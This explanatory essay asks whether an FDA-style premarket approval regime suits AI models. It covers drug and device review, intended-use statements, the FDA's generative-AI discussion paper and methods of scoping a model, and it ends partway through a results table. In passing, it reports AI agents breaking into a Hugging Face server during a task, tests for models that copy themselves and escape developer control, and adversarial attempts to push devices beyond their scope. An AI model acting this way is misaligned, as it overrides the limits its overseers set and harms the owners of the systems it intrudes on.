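# Premarket approval for AI models: intended uses, safety tests and independent auditors

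## How drugs and medical devices are approved, and how the idea came to AI

Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until a public authority has examined test evidence and agreed to the sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines and the riskiest medical devices in this way. Since the late 2010s, lawyers, computer scientists, company heads and policy institutes have proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence. Most of the recent proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies in the United States largely decide for themselves when such a model is ready for release.

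"An FDA for AI" can mean quite different things. The FDA has several review procedures, some much more demanding than others, and some of the plans described this way leave out its central power to refuse approval.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator both requires a firm to test its product before some further step and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step, wholly or in part. The step is usually sale or release, but it can come earlier. The FDA can veto trials on human beings, and an AI regulator could have the power to veto the training of a very large model.

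Several similar arrangements lack one of the two elements. A licence to operate, such as a bank's, determines who may do business, and the holder can usually release a new product without separate approval. A legislature can turn a licence into approval regulation by making it depend on tests of each product, and some of the AI proposals that use the word "licence" do this. A duty to notify requires less. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain large models to report safety test results to the federal government, but it gave no official the power to block a release because of bad results.

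Conformity assessment, which the European Union's AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems, comes closer to premarket approval because it happens before sale. The maker shows that the product meets legal requirements, in many cases by checking its own work and in others through a notified body, a private organisation that a state has authorised to make these assessments. A notified body can in effect veto a product by withholding its certificate, but no public regulator reviews the evidence for each product. An audit duty on its own requires a firm to let outsiders check its tests or its conduct, but the firm may still release the product if they find serious faults, unless another law stops it.

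Carpenter and Ezell insist on combining required trials with an approval decision because each strengthens the other. A regulator can dictate how firms run their trials because the firms need the results to win approval. The regulator's standard for release is also likely to be higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and the main cost of the system comes from those experiments rather than from the official decision. New drugs also earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, and a company that will seek approval for more drugs has good reason to keep the agency's trust.

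### The drug route

The firm that applies for a drug's approval is called the sponsor. It submits the evidence and is responsible for it, but need not be the firm that discovered the molecule. The FDA divides the sponsor's process into twelve steps, starting with animal testing. The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application, which describes the trials it proposes to run on people. Those trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts them on hold.

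Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, and tests for basic toxicity. Phase 2 enrolls a few dozen to about 300 patients who have the disease, and Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to about 3,000. Both later phases measure whether the drug works and what harm it does. Trials of this size can miss rare side effects before approval. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will most likely not appear among 3,000.

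After Phase 3 the sponsor submits a new drug application, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. The FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, lists what the application must include: reports on all studies, data and analyses, any data from trials abroad, safety updates, information about abuse of the drug, directions for use and a proposed label. Because the sponsor must report all studies, it may not leave out unsuccessful trials. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it if it isn't. If the application is complete, the review team has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund these reviews, and in return the agency accepts time goals for them.

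Reviewers divide the dossier by discipline. A physician and a statistician take the clinical data, a pharmacologist takes the animal studies, and a supervisor in each field checks the result. Meanwhile, inspectors travel to the trial sites and compare the forms that investigators sent to the sponsor with the original medical records and laboratory results, looking for data that someone has invented, altered or withheld. Around 2007, the FDA carried out 300 to 400 such inspections a year and classified about 3 percent of them as having numerous or serious deviations, such as falsified data. The agency also inspects the factory. A drug can change chemically when a firm scales up from trial batches to commercial ones, so the sponsor has to show that the commercial product is the same as the drug it tested.

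The review team recommends a decision, and a senior official makes it. In difficult cases, the FDA first consults an advisory committee of outside experts, whose advice it generally follows but does not have to. The official must judge whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use. Because the FDA assumes that every drug has side effects, it considers a drug safe when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

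If an application falls short, the agency sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" with the reasons. The sponsor can then correct the deficiencies and submit new information, ask for a hearing, or withdraw the application. If the agency decides to approve the drug, it works with the sponsor on the label, which is the prescribing information that describes the basis for the approval and how best to use the drug.

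The FDA has a quicker path, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious illnesses lacking a satisfactory treatment. It accepts a surrogate endpoint, meaning a laboratory finding that probably predicts a benefit, in place of the benefit itself. Most HIV drugs reached patients this way, based on findings such as lower levels of virus in the blood. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, did so on the results of three large Phase 2 studies. The sponsor must continue its studies after the drug is on sale, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they do not confirm the early results.

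Ordinary approvals also often come with commitments to further studies, and sponsors have a poor record of completing them. In a survey cited by Carpenter and Ezell, sponsors of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments (31 percent) five years later and had submitted another 8 for the agency to review. The agency also collects reports of adverse events, can demand changes to the label and can take a drug off the market. But the AI Now Institute, which favours tighter control of the technology industry, writes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the agency's power over a company is greatest just before market entry and drops markedly afterwards, which is consistent with the figures on unfinished studies.

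### Three routes for devices

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much evidence the sponsor must provide. Most Class I devices are exempt from premarket review, most Class II devices go through a procedure called 510(k), and most Class III devices need premarket approval, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*.

The 510(k) procedure is named after a section of the food and drug statute. Its official title, premarket notification, is somewhat misleading because the sponsor has to wait for an answer. The sponsor argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics*, from the health economics society ISPOR, includes X-ray machines and dialysis machines among its examples. If the FDA agrees with the sponsor, it "clears" the device. Because clearance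 is based on similarity, much of the assurance of safety comes from the older product.

A device that resembles nothing on the market automatically goes into Class III, even if it is fairly harmless. Through De Novo classification, the sponsor of a new type of device with low to moderate risk can submit evidence of safety and effectiveness and ask the FDA to move the device to Class I or II. Case Western Reserve University describes this as a second attempt after the FDA has found no equivalent device, but since 2012 sponsors have also been able to apply directly. Once the FDA grants the request, sponsors of later devices of the same type can use the new one as their point of comparison in a 510(k).

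Premarket approval in the narrow sense is the route for devices that support or sustain life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the most stringent type of device application. The sponsor submits laboratory studies on subjects such as toxicity, wear and shelf life. It also submits clinical investigations, including their protocols, adverse reactions, device failures, patient complaints and tabulated data from every subject. Penn State's *pma vs 510k* notes that the contents resemble those of a new drug application. A Class III device that does not meet the requirements is legally adulterated and cannot be marketed.

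Carpenter and Ezell's definition fits this last route and the drug route well. It fits 510(k) less well, because a comparison with an older device may require little new testing. An AI developer under a rule like 510(k) might only have to show that its new model resembles the previous one, while under a rule like premarket approval it would have to prove the new model's safety without relying on that resemblance.

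### How the FDA got its veto

Congress assembled these powers over seventy years, and disasters prompted some of the largest steps. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but a company could sell a new medicine without approval, and the government could only go to court afterwards. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938 and required sponsors to submit evidence of safety before sale. The veto was limited, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency acted.

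The FDA's veto was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, many of them in West Germany and Britain, where no comparable veto existed. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the American sponsor for better evidence, and the sponsor eventually withdrew its application. By then it had given the pills to more than a thousand American doctors under the loose rules for trials of the day. The scandal led Congress to pass the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required sponsors to prove with adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked. A drug could also no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected.

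The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 brought devices under a similar system. The law was more lenient toward products already in use before 28 May 1976, a cutoff that still appears in the FDA's *PMA Approvals*. Makers of older Class III devices did not have to apply for approval until the agency issued a specific regulation requiring it. The same rule applies to newer devices that the agency finds substantially equivalent to these older ones.

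### From drugs to algorithms

In 2017, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed premarket approval for algorithms in a law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. He wanted a federal agency with the power to keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, he likens complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, programs whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and compares the health crises in the FDA's history with the crises that dangerous algorithms might cause. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell asked for a body with the FDA's authority and the technical skill of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. They also wanted defined triggers for review, because not all code needs close oversight, much as the FDA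 has stronger powers over medicines than over nutritional supplements.

Both texts were about algorithms in general. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 attention moved to large general-purpose models, and on 16 May 2023 two witnesses brought the idea before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made three requests:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away again;
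- safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
- independent audits by experts who belong neither to the company nor to the agency.

Altman's plan counts as approval regulation because it includes tests before deployment, provided that the agency can block a model that fails. A licence for developers would not have been enough by itself. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a critic of the industry, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment, as Carpenter and Ezell report. Marcus wanted the regulator to balance risks against benefits, as the FDA does, while Altman proposed testing only for dangers.

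More detailed designs came over the following year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, described a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly for developing one. It cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator, similar to the FDA, that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop on what regulators of such models could learn from the FDA. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. Carpenter and Ezell's list for 2023 and 2024 also includes Microsoft, the Center for AI Policy, and the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the proposal, a licence would be required to develop a model, deploy it, or operate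 a large data centre.

Two more comparisons with the FDA appeared in 2024. In one, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a simple form of approval regulation would suit frontier AI, and urged policy experiments first. In the other, the AI Now Institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argued that FDA-style review carries over most directly to particular applications of AI, where an evaluator can check whether a product works for its purpose. For the general-purpose models underneath, it wanted, at a minimum, mandatory documentation that covers the training data. It also wanted regulators to examine effectiveness as well as safety, because weighing harms against benefits requires evidence of the benefits. By then the political moment of 2023 had passed, and the institute thought premarket enforcement of any kind was a distant prospect.

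### Hinton's proposal of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton brought the idea back into the news in the autumn of 2026. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton then took part in a closed briefing for US senators. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, the comparison with drugs came up at that briefing and he found it persuasive.

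Hinton argued for premarket approval of AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October. He said that drug makers have to convince the FDA before they can sell a new drug, which takes "about $1 billion worth of work". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as calling a process of this kind "the very least we should have for AI". Under his proposal, a company would have to prove to a federal regulator that its product is safe before releasing it. He was not asking for a halt to development, as the Financial Express points out, though he guessed that only "a year or two" remained before matters became much worse.

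In an interview that the Guardian published on 3 November, Hinton was more specific about the evidence companies should provide. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that they should give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm. He contrasted this with the history of thalidomide, which he took to show that it is wrong to release a product first and leave people to sue afterwards. "More good than harm" differs less than it seems to from the "safe" he had used in October, because the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks.

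It is less clear who the authority would be. The October proposal was for a federal regulator, but Libnanews, a Lebanese outlet, understood the November interview as a call for an international body. Hinton has also backed an international draft. According to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, Finland's president and 32 other countries support the draft, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. As Portfolio summarizes it, the draft would introduce mandatory testing, independent evaluation and common intergovernmental standards for the most advanced models. The summary mentions no power to forbid a release, and without one the draft would fall short of what Hinton himself asked for.

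Hinton left most of the design to others, and lawmakers and regulators would have to settle the exact rules, according to the Financial Express. The FDA weighs benefits against harms for a proposed use in a particular group of patients, but Hinton's November remarks leave a gap in the analogy because they do not specify the uses for which a general-purpose model would have to pass the same test.

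## Intended use: what a model would be approved for

A regulator that weighs benefits against harms, as Hinton proposes, first has to know what people will use the product for. In US device law, this purpose is the "intended use." It determines whether the FDA has authority over a product and what the sponsor has to prove about it.

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if the company sells it for ice lollies. The same test applies to software. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a program that only transcribes clinical notes. This program would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if it also suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions as a device.

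### How the law finds a maker's intent

An FDA regulation defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials infer that intent from the firm's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Labels and advertisements are the usual evidence, but a sales representative's remark can count too, and a disclaimer does not help the firm much if all the other evidence contradicts it.

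Officials may also consider whether a firm knows that people use its product for something it does not advertise. Since 2021, however, the regulation has barred the FDA from inferring a new intended use solely because a firm knows that health care providers use its device in that way. This limit applies to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from notification, so it does not obviously protect a product that is neither.

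The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. This definition depends more on the provider's own words than the American rule does, so a provider could gain an advantage by describing a narrow purpose. The Act reduces that advantage by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the stated purpose that is likely to result from ordinary human behaviour. A company that gives someone else's system a new, high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's legal duties.

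Neither definition depends on what a product can do. A kitchen knife can wound, but its maker does not intend it to. A product's purpose also does not specify the conditions in which it works. Engineers of self-driving vehicles describe those conditions separately, in an "operational design domain" that covers such things as road types, weather and time of day. If it starts to snow, a robotaxi's purpose is still to carry passengers, but it may be outside its domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that AI developers borrow the concept. She argued that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined domain, because a risk assessment has to start from an account of where and how the system will operate.

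### A use statement for a software-repair agent

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that fixes software bugs. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, without a person directing each step. The use statement for this product would have to cover its purpose and operating conditions, and might read as follows.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Users | Professional software developers who work for the organisation that maintains the code and can review changes to it |
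| Task | Given a bug report, find the fault in an existing Python or Java program, propose a repair and test it; no new features |
| Tools | Reading and editing files in one copy of one code repository, running the project's tests, searching a stored copy of the documentation |
| Environment | A sandbox, meaning an isolated computing environment, with no internet access, customer data or passwords to other systems; at most two hours per task |
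| Supervision | The agent works alone inside the sandbox. A developer reads every proposed change before accepting it, and reviews at most 20 a day. The agent cannot add changes to the main code or put them into service |
| Exclusions | Code that controls medical devices, vehicles, aircraft, power grids or industrial plants; looking for weaknesses in other people's software; writing attack code for use against a running system |

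The underlying model can almost certainly do far more than this. It might write poetry or find security holes in a stranger's software, and approval for repair work would not remove those capabilities. The sponsor should foresee misuse such as a developer accepting changes without reading them, or uploading a competitor's program and asking for its flaws. A developer who asks the agent to repair a Rust program is using it for its intended purpose, but outside the conditions for which the sponsor has evidence.

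The limit of 20 changes matters because a statement that a human reviews the changes could also describe a product that requires a developer to approve 500 a day. That developer would hardly read them, so a regulator could learn little about the product in use from tests with attentive reviewers.

Some requests will fall near the boundary however carefully the sponsor writes the statement. To repair a security flaw, the agent has to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and a good test of the repair often reproduces the attack. The statement allows such a test inside the sandbox and excludes attack code for a running system, although much of the same code could be used for both.

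### Why general-purpose models strain the concept

This table is harder to fill in for a general chatbot. If the sponsor lists the task as "answering questions and helping with writing", the approved use covers almost everything people do with the chatbot, and the regulator has no particular task, user or setting to judge.

Test scores depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. For example, a hypothetical model that correctly answers 99 percent of everyday questions and 80 percent of questions about drug doses would score about 98.8 percent overall if one request in a hundred were about doses, but 95.2 percent if one in five were. Neither average would help an official decide whether the everyday help justifies the harm from wrong doses, which may fall on different people from those who benefit.

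If the statement is narrow, a sponsor could apply for approval of its chatbot for drafting business letters, pass the tests easily, and then sell it to people who use it for many other purposes. The sponsor could instead list many uses and supply evidence for each, as a drug label can cover several diseases. But each added use would increase the cost, and no sponsor will list every purpose that millions of users think of.

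A regulator could avoid the problem in two ways. It could approve only the applications that companies build on a general model, which is where the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits best, but the model itself would then reach the public without approval. Or it could test the model for dangers regardless of its use, as Altman suggested in 2023. That makes sense for a danger such as help with building weapons, which does not depend on what the sponsor says the product is for. But these tests would not measure benefits, so the regulator could not use them to answer Hinton's question about good and harm.

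Medical companies have mostly applied for narrow uses. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to at least two generative devices that draft preliminary chest X-ray reports for a physician to review. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc talks with the user through a language model, but a fixed protocol determines what it does. That may explain why MedTech Dive, a trade publication, still wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

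A general chatbot that people use as a therapist is a much harder case. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. But OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, and its usage policies forbade tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, so the company's claims suggested that ChatGPT was not intended for medical use.

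The rest of the evidence about intent is less clear. OpenAI knew about the use and had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers to people in distress. If officials treated that work as evidence that the company intended to treat patients, they would punish the kind of precaution they want. But if they looked only at the company's claims, it could go on serving a very large number of distressed people without having to show how well the product serves them. The objective-intent rule permits either reading, and I doubt any rule based on the maker's intent can handle this case well.

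Clinical advice to professionals raises a similar problem. US law exempts some decision support software from device regulation, for instance when a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice, and FDA guidance explains how the agency applies the criteria. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter asked GPT-4 and Llama 3, general models with no FDA authorisation for clinical use, for decision support in clinical scenarios and compared the answers with those criteria. Across a range of scenarios, both models readily gave advice of the sort that the FDA would regulate as a device, and instructions to stay within the criteria did not reliably prevent it.

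The study was small and examined the type of advice the models gave, not whether it helped or harmed patients. But it does undermine a use statement that consists only of words, because the models functioned like clinical devices even though neither developer sold its model as one. A sponsor who wants a narrow approval would have to restrict the model's behavior as well as the uses listed on its label.

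### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices. Slides from its device researchers list "difficulty in defining scope of product's intended use" among the challenges of generative AI, which the FDA attributes partly to open-ended inputs and outputs. On 18 August 2026, its device centre asked for comments on a possible answer in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document contains 26 questions, has no legal force and leaves open whether the agency already has the authority to do what the document describes.

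Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency would therefore still judge each function by its intended use. It suggests placing the function on a grid with two axes.

One axis measures how independently the function acts, and has four positions. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, gives the FDA's examples. A risk score for a future heart problem only informs, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action. Functions in the other two positions act themselves, for instance by prescribing a drug, either under a professional's supervision or fully autonomously. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving treatment for a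 stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases.

Software that only gives advice can still rank high on the grid. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom, but ranks advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether chest pain requires an emergency visit, much higher. The FDA may also rank a function higher when its users cannot check the output, as is often true of patients. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer doesn't make it less directive. For chatbots, the agency would look at whole, realistic conversations, because one that starts with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do. This is close to the therapy case, but it applies only to products that already count as devices.

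The repair agent would be classed as "action-taking, supervised" on such a grid. Its exclusions keep it away from the severe end of the other axis, where a bad repair can kill someone, as in an insulin pump, rather than just lose money, as in a payroll program.

The FDA's second idea concerns the evidence. The agency has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it thinks the range may be too large for that with generative AI. Nobody tests a doctor on every possible case either. Examiners test the doctor's knowledge and reasoning, and senior colleagues then watch the doctor practise. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is considering a similar assessment of competence for devices, and that it cites researchers who find generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current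 frameworks.

The assessment would begin with benchmarks, standard tests that a sponsor can run many times without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the FDA's draft, and a sponsor would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, performing equally well for different groups of patients and staying within scope. To test scope, testers would try to push the device beyond its intended use with adversarial instructions, emotional pressure and long conversations. A device that refused too many proper requests would also fail.

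The sponsor would then have to confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA names five methods, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but clinicians do not see its answers;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

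For questions with no single right answer, the sponsor could compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the FDA also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A device that performs worse than a specialist may still be much better than no care, so the same results could support approval for a remote clinic and refusal for a large hospital.

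The FDA would test the finished product that users see. A general model's benchmark scores would probably not show that a device built on it is competent, because prompts, filters and the user interface change how the model performs. The general model's developer could choose to send the FDA confidential information in a "master file" for device makers to cite, but the file would not authorise the model for any use.

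I think the FDA's proposal is more like a hospital's decision about what a doctor may do than like a medical licence. A licence covers the whole profession, and hospitals then grant each doctor permission for particular procedures. The FDA's proposal similarly depends on the device's intended use. Licensing a model would be a bigger step. Examiners can infer a lot about a doctor from a limited exam because they know how people who pass it tend to perform elsewhere. They have much less experience with language models, which can answer a hard question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. The FDA's benchmark elements include paraphrases and repeated runs, which would catch some of those failures.

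### The responses

More than 500 comments arrived, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) called the grid a meaningful advance but complained that neither manufacturers nor reviewers could place a device on it consistently. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also feared that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risks. That seems right to me, and the same would happen if an AI regulator demanded much less evidence for "supervised" agents than for autonomous ones.

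Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the grid also does not help developers determine whether a function is a device or how positions on the grid correspond to the three device classes. Congress may settle part of this. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would specify which AI health products fall under the FDA and which under another federal office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

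The Chamber liked the competence assessment less. It wanted the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use, such as gathering a patient's information or recognising when to call for help, and to report where the system is unreliable. It thought broad claims of competence would suggest human-like abilities that the tests had not shown. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the FDA also wants to choose its tests by intended use.

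I think Lenz (2026) makes the more serious criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, finds most of the proposed testing familiar under new names. Her main objection is that pass marks should follow from a device's design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how a maker should write these for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should come before risk and testing. This is the same problem as with use statements, since the repair agent's table would be one source of such requirements and a general chatbot has no equivalent.

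The commentators also disagree about how much the law would have to change. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit within existing processes, although monitoring after sale might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts dramatic changes to the review system and, almost certainly, new legislation. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, had argued in response to an earlier FDA committee meeting that the existing framework was probably enough, RAPS reported.

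The FDA's most consequential suggestion may be its question about whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of real outputs and checks for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a premarket study captures one version of a product at one moment and costs so much that it can bankrupt a company before its first sale. The consultancy is not neutral, since it earns its living from premarket applications and has promoted the trade since 2024, but its point about versions is a good one. Lenz doubts that the agency will adopt the trade, because it has offered similar ones for other devices and then been reluctant to honour them. Drug sponsors' poor record of finishing the studies they promise at approval is another reason for caution.

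### Off-label use and the missing prescriber

People will use a model in ways its use statement doesn't cover. In medicine, prescribing a drug for an unapproved use is called off-label use, and it is legal and common. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated from a 2001 survey of US doctors that about 21 percent of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label. About 73 percent of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribed for pain, the off-label share was 83 percent.

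Off-label use can be good medicine, for instance when a child needs a drug that companies have tested only in adults, but on average it seems to carry more risk than approved use. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Tewodros Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. After adjusting for differences between patients, it found that the rate of adverse events was 44 percent higher for off-label uses than for approved ones. Off-label uses with strong scientific evidence behind them did not show a clear increase, so the evidence for a use appears to matter more than whether the use is approved.

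The FDA polices very little off-label use. It controls what companies sell and how they promote it, but US law leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, and the device statute expressly protects a practitioner's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition. State medical boards can discipline a doctor, patients can sue for malpractice, and insurers can refuse to pay. Companies face stricter rules, and in 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to pay $430 million over its promotion of gabapentin for unapproved uses. The courts have since made such cases harder. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned, on free speech grounds, a sales representative's conviction for truthful off-label promotion.

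This arrangement relies on the prescriber, a trained person who knows the patient, decides on each departure from the label, and can lose their licence over a bad decision. Most AI products have nobody in that position, so someone who asks a chatbot for therapy makes that decision for themselves.

For products that companies buy, the employer could take the doctor's role. A software firm that wanted to use the repair agent on Rust programs might appoint a qualified engineer to approve the new use, record the reasons and take responsibility for the result. The regulator could still forbid the listed exclusions outright. That would be stricter than medicine, where a doctor may legally override even a warning on the label. But employers lack a doctor's training and professional duties, and they profit from the wider use.

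Licensed professionals are a more natural choice in fields that have them, but they may not want the job. Provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A doctor can read the studies behind a drug but can't easily find out how a chatbot will behave outside the uses its maker tested.

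Unlike a drug company, which does not see who takes its pills, a sponsor that runs a model on its own servers can observe requests and block some of them. It could therefore enforce its use statement directly, but this would reduce users' privacy, and the sponsor would have a financial interest in interpreting the statement broadly. If the sponsor publishes open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and run, it gives up this control, and users decide what to use the model for.

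## Building a model that stays within its approved uses

Scoping means building or restricting a model so that it performs its approved uses and does little else. Companies already have commercial reasons to want this, since a shop loses money when its chatbot also gives free coding advice. Scoping would help regulators by limiting what a model can do beyond the uses they have assessed.

### Forbidden uses and approved uses

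A developer can block a list of forbidden uses and allow everything else, or allow a list of approved uses and block everything else. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Stephen Casper, 2023) compares these aims to a blacklist and a whitelist. Developers of general chatbots mostly use a blacklist, training the models to refuse help with weapons, for instance, and to attempt almost anything else.

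A list of approved uses suits premarket approval better than a list of forbidden ones, because the regulator has only seen evidence for the approved uses. An approved list also blocks uses that neither the sponsor nor the regulator considered, which a forbidden list would let through. Casper makes the same point about failures in general, arguing that developers can't test for problems they haven't imagined, but a model without abilities beyond its intended purpose has fewer ways to cause them.

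An approved list reduces a model's usefulness more, partly because it blocks many harmless requests. A developer using the software-repair agent might ask it to translate a Japanese comment in the code or explain the terms of a software licence, but neither task is in the use statement.

The other drawback is that narrow jobs often require broad knowledge. A bug report, for example, is written in ordinary language, and the bug may involve tax rules or time zones. Casper warns that models trained only on carefully selected text might not be capable enough for the applications people want. A sponsor will usually start with a general model and then restrict it.

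### Instructions, refusals and classifiers

The simplest restriction is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the sponsor places before every request. For example, the sponsor might instruct the model to repair code and decline all other requests. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, and the model might not follow the instructions.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The sponsor collects permitted requests with good answers and unwanted requests with refusals, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model reproduces those answers and refusals. In preference training, each request comes with a better and a worse answer, and the model learns to favour the better one.

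A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Each gives the text a score, and the system blocks text whose score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more unwanted requests but also more legitimate ones. A probe is a classifier that examines the model's internal activity instead of the text.

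Another method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model to change that internal activity. The training pushes the activity far from its normal pattern on unwanted requests, so that the answer becomes incoherent, and keeps it close to normal on permitted ones.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared all of these except separate text classifiers in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). One of their experiments is fairly close to the repair agent's case. They permitted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, only to work out the result of a described function and to solve simple maths problems. They trained it to reject six other kinds of task, such as summarising news. Then they tested it on kinds of request that had not appeared in training, including general ones such as writing a recipe. The table gives the average share of requests that the model rejected. All the trained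 versions also had the system prompt.

| Method | Permitted requests | Unwanted, of a kind seen in training | Unwanted, of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
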